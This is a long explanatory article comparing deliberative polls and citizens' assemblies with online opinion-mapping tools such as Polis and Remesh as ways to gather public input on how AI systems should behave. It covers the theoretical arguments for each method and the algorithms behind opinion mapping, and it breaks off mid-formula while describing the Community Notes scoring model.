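# Deliberative Polls and Citizens' Assemblies Compared with Online Opinion Mapping as Public Input on AI Values

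## What the two methods are and what "considered public judgment" claims

Companies that build AI systems, and some governments, have begun to ask members of the public how those systems should behave, mostly in one of two ways. Organisers of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies recruit a sample of people, brief them on a question and have them discuss it under moderation. Organisers of online opinion mapping, on platforms such as Polis and Remesh, let large numbers of people write short statements and vote on one another's, and an algorithm then picks out the statements with support in groups that otherwise disagree. Developers can quote either result as the view of the public, but the two methods differ a good deal in what participants know, hear and think about before they give that view.

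Take a question that organisers have put to the public in both ways: may a chatbot act as a user's romantic partner? A company that trains a chatbot cannot leave this open. When a user declares love to it, the model will play along, deflect or refuse, and the company's choices in training largely settle which. If the company consults nobody, its own staff make that choice for every user. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of a year of international consultations, opens with this complaint: a small number of people make decisions about AI that will affect everyone. Companies have commercial motives as well. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, lists among the benefits foresight into what users want, and trust and legitimacy with them.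 (CDDRL is the university centre that houses Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.)

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, who now directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to correct a weakness in ordinary opinion polls. The lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this weakness to "rational ignorance", meaning that people have little reason to study a public issue, so a conventional poll picks up their impressions of headlines. A deliberative poll surveys a sample, gives the same people information and a chance to argue, and then asks them the same questions again.

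Meta used this procedure for the romance question in October 2023, in a forum on chatbots with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the forum as four separate deliberations, each in its own language. The polling firm YouGov recruited people from its online panels and gave them the first survey. The organisers invited some of those who expressed interest to the event and assigned others to a control group, which answered both surveys but did not join the discussions. The control group is meant to show whether a change in opinion came from the event or would have happened anyway, for example because of that month's news.

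Participants then received briefing material that an advisory committee had vetted. It set out 38 policy proposals, with background and arguments for and against. Three concerned romance between users and chatbots. One would have developers train chatbots to keep to friendly companionship. Another would let users who had been told what they were dealing with use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". The third would allow any legal use, whether or not users had been told.

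An observer from Democracy Technologies, an online publication, watched one group discuss the proposal about informed users. The participants sat in video rooms of about 8 to 12 people, pressed a button to join a queue and had 45 seconds each. Software ran the discussion instead of the trained human moderator used in the classic design. The first speaker saw no problem as long as users were informed. Another found the idea creepy, then added that it could be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. There were long silences because many people did not realise they could give up the rest of their turn. Some participants kept their cameras off and never spoke, even when the software prompted them. An organiser can therefore report only that everyone had the opportunity to discuss the question.

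On each of the two days, the groups drew up questions and voted on which ones to put to a panel of six experts, who answered them in a plenary session. After the weekend, the participants filled in the second survey individually, without having to reach agreement. The result is a set of before-and-after percentages on proposals that other people had written. Meta's generative AI and governance teams had chosen the topics with the Stanford team.

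### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly ends in a text written by its members. The organisers first choose participants by lot, which is called sortition, and usually adjust the selection to match the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Assemblies belong to a family of small deliberating bodies called "mini-publics". Chwalisz (2019) reports that many scholars define mini-publics by their careful, open discussion of the evidence and their representativeness through random selection.

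Citizens' assemblies take more of their members' time than most forms of consultation. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sets a minimum of one full day in its study *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, and many assemblies run much longer. The OECD divides the process into learning, deliberation, recommendations and response. An assembly on companion chatbots might spend its first sessions hearing from psychologists, developers and people who use the chatbots. Members would then weigh this evidence in small groups with skilled facilitators, look for common ground and draft recommendations in their own words. Assemblies commonly close with a vote on the draft, often one recommendation at a time. The convening authority then replies to each recommendation and gives its reasons.

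The drafting stage matters for a question like this one. Members might decide that adults may switch on a romantic mode if the product regularly reminds them what it is and the company keeps children out. A deliberative poll could produce that answer only if somebody had put it on the questionnaire. But a jointly written text shows less about how opinion is spread among the members, unless the organisers publish the votes alongside it. In *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, Ovadya (2023) describes deliberative polls as focusing on changes in individual choices rather than on collective conclusions.

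### Polis and Remesh

Polis is an open-source web application. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked on the software, advise in their paper *Polis* against narrow yes-or-no prompts because the resulting conversation varies too little for the method to map. An organiser would therefore ask something broader than "May a chatbot be a romantic partner?", such as how chatbots should treat people who use them for company. One of the statements would then cover romance, for example "A chatbot should never tell a user that it loves them".

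Organisers usually enter some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Each participant sees statements one at a time, in a partly random order, and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can add it as a new statement, which the software sends to other participants, in some set-ups only after a moderator approves it. Meanwhile, the software sorts participants who vote alike into opinion groups. The final report shows which statements set each group apart and which had support across all groups, according to a score that combines the groups' agreement rates.

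Small and colleagues deliberately left reply threads out of Polis because threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic. As a result, a participant who thinks a statement about romantic chatbots is wrong can vote against it or write an opposing one, but cannot ask its author for a reason. People who take part early also miss statements written later unless they return.

On Remesh, a commercial platform, the organiser leads a group through a series of questions. Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system* describes five steps for each question: the organiser poses an open question, participants answer in their own words, they rate some of each other's answers, the software predicts how each participant would have voted on the answers they did not see, and the organiser gets results for the whole group and for each demographic segment. Remesh differs from Polis in two ways.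 It compares groups that the organiser defined beforehand, for instance by age or country, whereas Polis finds its groups in the votes. Also, the percentage of people who "agree" with an answer on Remesh is an estimate based partly on predicted votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project uses Remesh for its Global Dialogues, a recurring international consultation. Sessions last between 15 and 60 minutes, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, gives an example of the open format. The organisers asked participants what an AI had said or done that made it seem conscious or able to understand their emotions, and 49 participants agreed with the answer "It started slowly changing its tone". The project also reports that 17% of participants found AI romantic partners acceptable. In Meta's forum, about 37% in each country supported letting informed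 users have such relationships. The gap should not be attributed to deliberation, because the forum asked about permission and the dialogues asked about acceptability, and many people disapprove of things they would not forbid.

### Online or in person, discussing or voting

Comparisons of the two methods often confuse mode with design by contrasting "face-to-face deliberation" with "online platforms". Mode is whether people meet in person or online, and design is whether they discuss a question or write and vote on statements.

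Only some of the processes that recruit and brief a sample are face-to-face. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the classic deliberative poll as bringing its sample together in one place for a weekend, but most deliberative polls on AI have taken place online. Meta's 2023 forum ran by video on a platform that Stanford built. According to Stanford CDDRL, the same platform has hosted Meta's other Community Forums and is the venue for the industry-wide forum on AI agents.

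Opinion mapping can be combined with face-to-face discussion and learning. Small and colleagues describe how the organisers of vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process for drafting regulation, used Polis to map opinion on Uber and other issues, then held face-to-face dialogue on the way to legislation. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) presents a procedure on Remesh in which participants first learn about an issue, then answer questions, evaluate each other's answers and reflect on representative views. So if a deliberative poll held by video and a Polis conversation produced different conclusions about romantic chatbots, being online could not explain the difference, because both were online. Likelier explanations would be the recruitment, the briefing, the discussion and the wording of the questions.

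### The claim to considered public judgment

Considered public judgment is what a population, or a sample representing it, thinks after learning about a question and weighing competing reasons. Advocates of deliberation often use the phrase. The OECD guide *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* contrasts "considered public judgements" with "public opinions". In the announcement from Stanford CDDRL, a Meta vice-president says the company's forums provide "people's considered feedback".

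The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab presents the changes of opinion in a deliberative poll as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that this claim is counterfactual, because it describes a hypothetical public that is better informed than the real one. Nobody can observe that public directly. Accepting the claim therefore means believing both that the participants thought the question through, rather than just skimming the briefing, and that they were representative enough for the rest of the population to have reached roughly the same conclusions by doing the same.

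Chang and colleagues also count opinions that did not change as considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. In Brazil, for example, support for romantic use by informed users stood at about 38% both before and after the deliberation. Counting such opinions seems right, since people can examine a view and keep it. But a considered opinion then cannot be distinguished from an unexamined one from the survey figures alone, so the evidence has to come from the process. The forum's organisers collected some of this evidence by asking five factual questions about chatbots in both surveys, to see whether participants had learned anything.

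The literature is fairly consistent about what such a process needs. The requirement of random selection comes from work on mini-publics. Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, list balanced briefing materials, moderated small groups and sessions with competing experts and politicians, all before the second survey. Work on opinion mapping also addresses how software turns many inputs into one result. The following five conditions are this reference's own checklist, based on those sources.

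1. A representative public: the participants resemble the population in whose name the organisers report, in their attitudes as well as their demographics.
2. Balanced information: the participants receive accurate material that covers the main arguments on each side.
3. Contact with opposing reasons: the participants meet the reasons of people who disagree with them and have a chance to respond.
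4. Views recorded after reflection: the organisers take as the result what participants think after the learning and weighing, and not what they thought on arrival.
5. A faithful published result: the published account matches what the participants concluded, including where they remained divided.

Revel, who works at Meta's AI research lab, and Pénigaud offer a simpler distinction between two criteria. The mirror criterion is whether people can recognise themselves in the picture a method gives of them. The reflective criterion is whether they have weighed their own view among plural and conflicting values. Of the conditions listed above, a representative public and a faithful result serve mainly the mirror criterion, while the other three serve the reflective one. An ordinary opinion poll can meet the mirror criterion very well even when respondents have given the issue almost no thought.

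In their summary table, Revel and Pénigaud credit deliberative polling with both criteria and Polis and Remesh with the mirror alone. They are less strict elsewhere in the paper, where a section heading puts the two platforms under "reflective opinions" and the text beneath it calls the Polis process "minimally reflective". The inconsistency is understandable, because reading and voting on fifty statements by strangers takes some thought. Ovadya, who is sympathetic to these systems, holds that a single isolated round will "only elicit gut opinions, not considered judgments", but that repeated rounds, in which participants respond to earlier results, overcome part of the problem. How much repeated rounds help depends on what happens between the votes. A participant who sees herself on the Polis map among the opponents of romantic chatbots has learned where she stands relative to everyone else,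 but she may not have seen any reasons for the other side's view.

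## Arguments for and against letting each method speak for the public

Members of the public have no special expertise on AI or most other policy questions, so an institution needs a reason to listen to their advice. Fishkin's reason, in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, is that some policy questions depend on values. His example is gene drives, which are engineered genetic changes that spread through a wild population. Releasing one against malaria mosquitoes might save many lives but might also deprive other species of food. Scientists can estimate those effects, but deciding how much weight each deserves is a value judgment, and scientists who make it without the public will probably rely on their own values. Fishkin doubts that an ordinary poll can supply the public's judgment, because words like "liberty" and "equality" soon become slogans when they aren't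 tied to a concrete choice.

### Fishkin's argument

Fishkin does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a question of public values, the advice worth having is what the public would want done if it considered the question under good conditions.
2. Good conditions mean accurate arguments for and against each proposal, time to discuss them in depth, and answers to the questions that come up.
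3. The participants resemble the public at the outset, in their attitudes as well as their demographics.
4. They deliberate under good conditions, and the deliberation accounts for any change in their views.
5. So the views they hold at the end show what the public would think if it did the same.

Fishkin wants a Deliberative Poll's sample to be large enough for organisers to check how representative it is and whether changes in opinion exceed chance, so he rejects juries as too small, even enlarged ones of about 25. He also uses a control group, and he has participants give their final views in confidential questionnaires because people who have to agree on a verdict tend to go along with the crowd.

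Random sampling alone does not justify the claim that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think after deliberating. Researchers can use a random sample to estimate what the population thinks now, within a margin of error. A deliberative poll is closer to a medical trial, in which researchers treat a sample and infer how everyone else would respond to the same treatment. In the poll, the treatment includes a particular briefing, set of experts and set of moderators. Another team might write an equally balanced briefing and get a different result. A whole country would also deliberate amid campaigns and news coverage, which a weekend event mostly keeps out.

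In 2011, the Japanese government was considering whether to privatise the pension system. Initial polls showed close to 70% of the public in favour, but in a deliberative poll, support fell from 69% beforehand to 29% afterwards. The 69% was an estimate of what people in Japan thought, while the 29% was an estimate of what they would have thought after a similar weekend of deliberation. A headline saying that the Japanese public had turned against private pensions would therefore have been false. Fishkin has been open about this from the start. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* quotes his 1991 book, which presents the poll as a model of the opinions people would hold if they had a better opportunity to weigh the issues.

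### Lafont's objection and the replies

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people who did not deliberate have no reason to go along with those who did. In the abstract of her 2015 paper, reprinted in *Lafont* (2020) on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, she argues that the general use of mini-publics to shape policy would make the democratic system as a whole less legitimate. In her later book, *Democracy Without Shortcuts*, she responds to Fishkin's admission that a deliberative poll leaves the rest of the population "largely untouched" by writing, "This is precisely the problem!" Fishkin has answered that it is precisely the solution, since governments otherwise have to follow opinions that people have barely thought about or ignore the public altogether.

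In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont distinguishes three senses of "blind deference" and rejects it in the political sense. A person defers blindly in this sense when she has no reason to expect that the decision will match the one she would make herself if she had the relevant information and time to think. A person can know little about a subject without deferring blindly, as when a voter who knows almost nothing about pensions follows a party because it shares her values.

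Suppose 60% of a deliberating sample would let informed adults have romantic relationships with chatbots, and a woman outside the sample is against it. On Lafont's view, she has no more reason to think that the 60% share her values than that the 40% do. Being told that the majority is probably right would not help her much either. The majority might have been moved by respect for adult choice, evidence that harm is rare, or sympathy for lonely people, and each reason would commit her to different views on other questions. She cannot accept the conclusion as her own until she knows which reason she is relying on.

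The point about reasons is good, but the claim that an outsider has no reason at all to expect agreement seems too strong. If the woman knows nothing about how she differs from the sample, a 60–40 split gives her some reason to expect that she would have ended up in the majority. Lafont grants that a citizen does not defer blindly if she accepts majority rule because it is most likely to give her what she wants over time. The same reasoning should apply to a large representative sample. It fails when the woman knows she is unusual in a relevant way, for example because her religion shapes her view of intimacy. She would then learn more from results broken down by such traits than from the overall percentage.

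Citizens who lack the time to study an issue might rely on a mini-public without deferring to it blindly by treating it as a trusted proxy, as the political scientists MacKenzie and Warren proposed in 2012. They could, for instance, follow its recommendation in a referendum. Lafont objected in 2015 that this works only if the mini-public is unanimous, since otherwise people do not know which side shares their values. She also worried that if passive voters raise support for a recommendation from 65% to 80% just because a mini-public made it, opponents would face what misleadingly looks like an overwhelming public verdict.

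Fishkin replies that a well-run deliberative poll also shows why opinions changed. In the Japanese case, he says, people did not want to carry the investment risk of their own retirement. Anyone who hears this can ask whether the risk bothers her too. This is probably the best reply, but it changes the poll's purpose, because she is now using it as a source of arguments and making up her own mind.

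Lafont welcomes that use. In book passages excerpted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she suggests that minorities could cite a mini-public's considered opinion against an entrenched majority. But advisory use also has difficulties. Lafont (2017) points out that if citizens must ratify a recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it, their uninformed opinions still decide the matter. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) note in *Scaling Up?* that earlier research on public perceptions of mini-publics had overlooked the damage that might follow when authorities ignore the advice.

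Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, would instead give mini-publics real power. Her "open mini-publics" are large assemblies chosen by lot that stay connected to everyone else, for example through online platforms where outsiders can contribute. She argues that their members are democratic representatives because everyone is equally eligible to serve and the assemblies stay open to the public. Shao Ming Lee defends empowered mini-publics on related grounds, arguing that their members remain ordinary, accountable and connected to the broader public. Both arguments concern public institutions, and they give much less support to a company that recruits from a commercial survey panel, sets the agenda and decides afterwards which results to use.

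### The argument for opinion mapping

Fishkin accepts that a deliberative poll leaves most people out. He describes a "trilemma" in which familiar democratic institutions can secure any two of political equality, deliberation and mass participation, but not all three. Opinion mapping prioritizes mass participation. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a linguistic anthropologist's study of how the developers of Polis talk about democracy, quotes co-founder Colin Megill on why the software has no reply button. Megill says most people on social media read and never write because writing takes effort, whereas a click takes "almost no calories". Polis therefore makes voting the main activity, aiming to engage everyone who turns up.

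Another advantage of opinion mapping is that participants write much of the agenda. Revel and Pénigaud observe that pollsters shape opinion by choosing which issues to ask about and how, and that citizens' assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions their sponsors give them. They rate framing as significant in deliberative polls and light in Polis and Remesh. Organisers of opinion mapping still choose the topic, but participants who think the question is wrong can say so in a statement to the others.

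The most distinctive part of the case is what Revel and Pénigaud call the bridging hypothesis, that a statement represents a group if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. No algorithm can establish this, because it is a claim about what ought to count as the public's voice. It is attractive because a simple majority may consist of one large faction, and an institution that acts on that faction's wishes takes a side. Support from several factions suggests common ground on which the institution can act without taking a side. According to Connor, the co-founder Christopher Small told an audience of programmers that once you "take out all of the political manoeuvrings", there are pieces of a collective consciousness that can bring different sides together.

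### Objections to bridging

People who disagree about most things can still share a first impression or a mistake, so agreement across groups may not survive reflection. Japanese support for private pensions was broad before the deliberation and collapsed during it. The published percentages do not show whether that early support extended across opinion groups, but if it did, a Polis conversation could have reported privatisation as common ground.

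Cross-group support is also a relative measure. In Revel and Pénigaud's example, a statement backed by 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans counts as more bridging than one backed by 80% and 10%, even though most people in both parties do not back the first statement. A demand that matters a great deal to one group will also score badly if other groups reject it, whatever its merits. Minorities may therefore do worse under bridging than in the kind of mini-public that Lafont wants them to be able to cite.

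Connor has a deeper complaint about the word "consensus". In the tradition of deliberative democracy, people produce consensus by talking to each other. The developers of Polis treat it as a pattern already present in people's opinions, which software can "surface". A Dutch civic association tried Polis once and gave it up partly for this reason. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told Connor that the software had identified consensus between statements with no substantive connection. He is only one organiser, and Connor found no other public criticism of this kind. But the objection to the word is fair, because calling a list of popular statements "consensus" suggests that people worked something out together, when the list only shows what they currently think.

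Connor also warns of "illusions of consensus", in which vague statements attract agreement that nobody could act on. Her evidence for this concerns language models more than Polis itself. The developers gave Anthropic's model Claude data from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and prompted it to write statements likely to win consensus. One of these was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents never voted on Claude's statements, and the human-written ones they did vote on look more specific. Among the ten with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement, one was that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it (509 agreed and 23 disagreed), and several were complaints about cable and internet prices.

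So the Bowling Green data do not show that bland statements win on Polis. But Connor ranked statements by overall votes rather than by the cross-group score. Local government may also be an easy case, since residents know which roads are congested. Questions about how AI should behave tend to elicit statements such as "AI should respect human dignity", which almost anyone can support while disagreeing about how to apply them. Fishkin's remark about slogans applies fairly well to such statements.

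The same example is relevant to the worry that reports will leave out conflict. Connor finds that Claude's statements played down the residents' suspicion of developers and officials, while the official report on the conversation highlighted it. Polis also reports divisive statements, so conflict is left out only when somebody publishes the agreement alone. That is tempting for a company that wants a list of principles to train a model on.

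### Advice or decision

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the outputs of such tools should guide collective decisions without binding anyone. They compare them to compasses, which indicate a direction but do not prescribe a route. Their main reason is that the will of the public has no definite content apart from the procedure used to find it. They illustrate this with seven voters and three options:

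| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the winner is a, which four of the seven voters rank first. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, b wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different winners from the same rankings. Opinions also depend on how organisers collect them, for example in public or in secret.

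This reasoning applies to deliberative polls as much as to Polis. An organiser who rewords a proposal, drops an option or reports average ratings instead of majorities may get a different answer from the same participants. Deliberation can make participants' views better informed, but the organiser still has to make these choices.

Revel and Pénigaud's other arguments against binding use are aimed mainly at language models and apply to other methods to varying degrees. They argue that citizens cannot consent to a process they do not understand. This is a serious problem for a model that summarises thousands of comments but much less serious for before-and-after percentages, and they rate both deliberative polls and Polis as interpretable. They also argue that a language model cannot answer for its output. Participants in a deliberative poll could answer for theirs, but nobody can vote them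 out, and their questionnaires are confidential, which protects them from group pressure but also means that no one has to defend the result. Members of a citizens' assembly are more answerable because they claim joint authorship of their recommendations. Revel and Pénigaud take their objection about blind deference from Lafont, who originally developed it against mini-publics.

The advisory rule therefore generally applies to deliberative polls too, although governments have sometimes come close to exempting them. Fishkin reports that South Korea used a deliberative poll in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Keeping public input advisory does not fully prevent misuse either. The misuses Revel and Pénigaud fear include justifying decisions after the fact, and an organisation that can ignore advice can also publicise only the advice it likes.

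### What the evidence would have to show

For Fishkin's argument to succeed in a given case, the sample would have to match the population in its initial attitudes, including those that affect people's willingness to give up a weekend. Participants' opinions would also have to change more than those of a comparable control group, or hold steady for reasons that participants can give. Transcripts could help show whether arguments, rather than a dominant speaker or a slanted briefing, caused the changes. The most direct test would be to repeat the process with separate samples and different but equally balanced briefings. If the samples reached similar conclusions, it would be much easier to believe that the wider public would too. To answer Lafont, organisers would also have to publish participants' reasons and the minority's views in a form that outsiders can use.

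The case for opinion mapping depends on who took part and on whether the opinion groups match real divisions in the population. Agreement between two groups of technology enthusiasts is little evidence of what a country thinks. A bridging statement would need high support within each group, and wording specific enough that people who agree with it would also agree on what to do. Meeting these conditions would be enough to claim common ground in present opinion. To show considered judgment, organisers would have to put the bridging statements to a representative sample, with the best arguments against them, and see which ones keep their support.

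## What the opinion-mapping algorithms compute

Polis and Remesh both work from a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because almost no one votes on every statement. The platforms have to handle the missing votes, divide participants into groups and turn the groups' votes into a ranking of statements. The choices made at each step can change which statement ranks first.

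### From votes to a map

Polis records an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills in the average of other people's votes on it, as Small and colleagues explain. Suppose 100 people vote on "A chatbot should never tell a user that it loves them", and 60 agree, 20 disagree and 20 pass. The average is 0.4, so Polis enters 0.4 for everyone who didn't see the statement. Polis needs these filled-in values to draw its map of opinion, but it calculates agreement rates from real votes only.

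The analysis excludes participants with fewer than seven votes, because they would otherwise clump in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, close to 2,000 people took part and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After moderation and the seven-vote cutoff, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

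Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce 98 dimensions, one for each statement, to two that can be drawn as a map. The first axis is the weighted combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the second is the combination that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. In the Uber conversation, the first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes. The second seemed to follow attitudes to regulation and accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variance.

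The placeholders make people who voted on only a few statements look like moderates. The analysis begins by subtracting each column's average, which turns every placeholder into a zero and puts these participants near the centre of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is therefore placed twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". They also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as votes, which made the correction too weak in heavily moderated conversations.

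### From the map to opinion groups

Polis then sorts participants into groups by their position on the map, using K-means clustering. This method places K centres on the map, where K is the number of groups, and assigns each participant to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its participants and repeats both steps until the groups settle. To reduce computation, Polis first makes 100 small clusters, then tries combining them into two, three, four and five groups. It keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the others. Polis switches to a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row, so that the display doesn't change constantly.

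Because the search for the number of groups starts at two, Polis always sorts participants into at least two opinion groups, even if they have no clear divisions. It can also miss real divisions. Parents and non-parents might disagree sharply about a few statements on children and chatbots, but if those statements contribute little to the two axes, both can end up in the same group.

The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the software, writes in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups and that K-means can find only a limited range of patterns. The project accepts this limitation because the method is predictable and its results are easy to interpret.

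### Representative statements

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement. The obvious estimate is the number of agree votes divided by the number of votes, but this is undefined when nobody has voted and jumps to 0% or 100% after a single vote. Polis therefore adds 1 to the first number and 2 to the second:

P = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

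The estimated agreement, P, is one half when there are no votes. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers P as much as a disagreement does.

Polis uses these estimates to find the statements that set a group apart. The representativeness of a statement for a group is P inside the group divided by P among everyone else. If 48 of 60 people in group A agree with a statement and 9 of 20 in group B do, the two estimates are 49/62 = 0.79 and 10/22 = 0.45. By this ratio, members of A are about 1.7 times as likely as members of B to agree. Polis does the same calculation for disagreement. It then multiplies the ratio by a test statistic that measures confidence in the difference, so that a large gap based on a few votes does not dominate. For each group, it looks first for statements the group agrees with, and considers ones the group rejects only if it finds none.

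Revel and Pénigaud give a different version in a footnote, which adds 2 to the agreements and 1 to the votes and divides the outsiders' estimate by the group's. This appears to be a slip. If all 60 voters in a group agreed, the estimated probability would be 62/61, which is more than 1. Dividing in that order would also give the lowest ratios to the statements most typical of a group. Small and colleagues and The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* both add 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes. Revel and Pénigaud's argument doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

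### Group-informed consensus

To find bridging statements, Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The product is the group-informed consensus score. The following example has two groups and three statements:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | P in A | P in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 of 60 | 9 of 20 | 71% | 49/62 = 0.79 | 10/22 = 0.45 | 0.36 |
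| 2 | 36 of 60 | 14 of 20 | 62.5% | 37/62 = 0.60 | 15/22 = 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.56 |

Statement 1 is more popular than statement 2 but ranks lower because fewer than half of group B agree with it. The designers intended this. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the score as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority" and notes that even a small group united against a statement can block it. If two groups of 60 agree unanimously with a statement and all eight members of a third group disagree, the score is about 0.10. A statement with 75% support in each group would score about 0.42.

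Statement 3 ranks highest with only four votes. The added constants lower its two estimates from 100% to 75%, but it still ranks above statements that 80 people have voted on. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore set a minimum number of votes, or at least print the vote count beside each score.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five. Scores from different conversations are therefore not comparable, and a score of 0.41 does not mean that 41% of participants, or of any one group, agreed.

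The scores depend even more on how the software groups the voters. Suppose it had split the same 80 voters into two groups of 40. With 29 supporters in one group and 28 in the other, statement 1 would score 0.49. Statement 2, with 25 supporters in each group, would score 0.38, so the ranking would reverse even though no one had changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

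### Why some votes are missing

Polis does not choose at random which statement to show next. It gives every statement a priority and draws from the list with probabilities in proportion to it:

Priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here P(agree) and P(pass) are estimates for all participants together, and N is the number of votes so far. E is how far from the centre of the map a participant would be if they had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else, so it is large for statements that separate people. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling towards 1 as votes come in. For statement 3 in the table, which has four votes, it is about 5.6. Squaring makes statement 3 about 31 times as likely to appear next as an otherwise similar statement with 80 votes. A statement with a high score based on only a few votes will therefore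 usually soon get enough votes to test that score, unless it arrives shortly before the conversation closes.

A drawback of the formula is that it shows statements less often if they do badly early on. If the first voters mostly reject a statement, so that its estimated agreement is 10% instead of 50%, its chance of appearing falls by a factor of 25. Many of the people who would have supported the statement may therefore never see it.

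The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that the priorities are meant to favour statements that help to place people on the map, could foster consensus or are new. This makes good use of participants' time, but it also means that the gaps in the matrix are not random. The Project's *Semi Randomly* notes that divisive statements appear more often and those that people pass on appear less often. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the assumptions behind their correction for missing votes. Timing also affects who votes on each statement. If a campaign group sends its members to the conversation on the first day, a different mix of people will vote on statements written on the third day than on those written on the first.

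### Remesh's predicted votes

The matrix has many more gaps on Remesh, where almost every participant writes an answer for others to judge. One Remesh question in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) had 307 participants and 306 answers, or about 94,000 possible votes. If each person had rated 15 answers, participants would have cast about 5% of those votes.

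Remesh predicts how participants would vote on the answers they did not vote on. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), the platform trains a model for this on participants' agreement votes and their choices between pairs of answers.

The prediction method, which Konya and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the meaning of each answer with participants' existing votes. A language model represents each answer as a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The votes show which participants tend to agree. If a woman has supported several answers calling for warnings on companion chatbots, the method will probably predict that she would support another, especially if people who vote like her have supported it.

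Revel and Pénigaud put the method's reported accuracy at 75 to 80%. How impressive that is depends on how often participants agree. If they agree with 70% of the answers they see, a program that always predicted "agree" would be right 70% of the time.

Mistakes about individuals do not necessarily cancel out in the group's percentage. Suppose that 90% of a group would agree with an answer, and the model classifies 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents correctly. It will predict 74% support. For an answer that only 10% support, it will predict 26%. Such errors pull every percentage towards 50 and make groups look more alike than they are, which is a problem in a search for common ground. Remesh's actual errors may follow a different pattern, and the real votes in the mix reduce their effect. But an overall accuracy figure can't show whether the percentages are distorted in this way. Organisers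 would need to report accuracy separately for each group and compare the predicted percentages with a full set of real votes.

### Groups that the organiser chooses

Remesh scores an answer by its lowest approval rate among the organiser's preset groups (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*). By this rule, statement 1 in the table would score 45% and statement 2 would score 60%. This score is easier to interpret than the product Polis calculates, because a score of 60% means that at least 60% of every group agreed.

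Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, with each party united on its own issues, to show how little support a winning answer may need. If only one Democrat and one Republican supported an answer, its minimum support across the two parties would be 1%, and it would outrank an answer that every Republican and no Democrat supported, whose minimum would be 0%.

The organiser also has to choose the right groups. Left and right are a common choice. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, bridging between such groups could plausibly make politically moderate comments more visible while leaving people with more varied views unrepresented. On companion chatbots, the main division may instead be between people who use them and people who do not, and an organiser who didn't ask about use would miss it.

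*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, used two methods side by side. The first selected statements whose lowest agreement rate across demographic groups exceeded a threshold. The second came from Community Notes, the system that X uses to choose fact-checking notes. Its algorithm approximates each vote with a sum:

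vote = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

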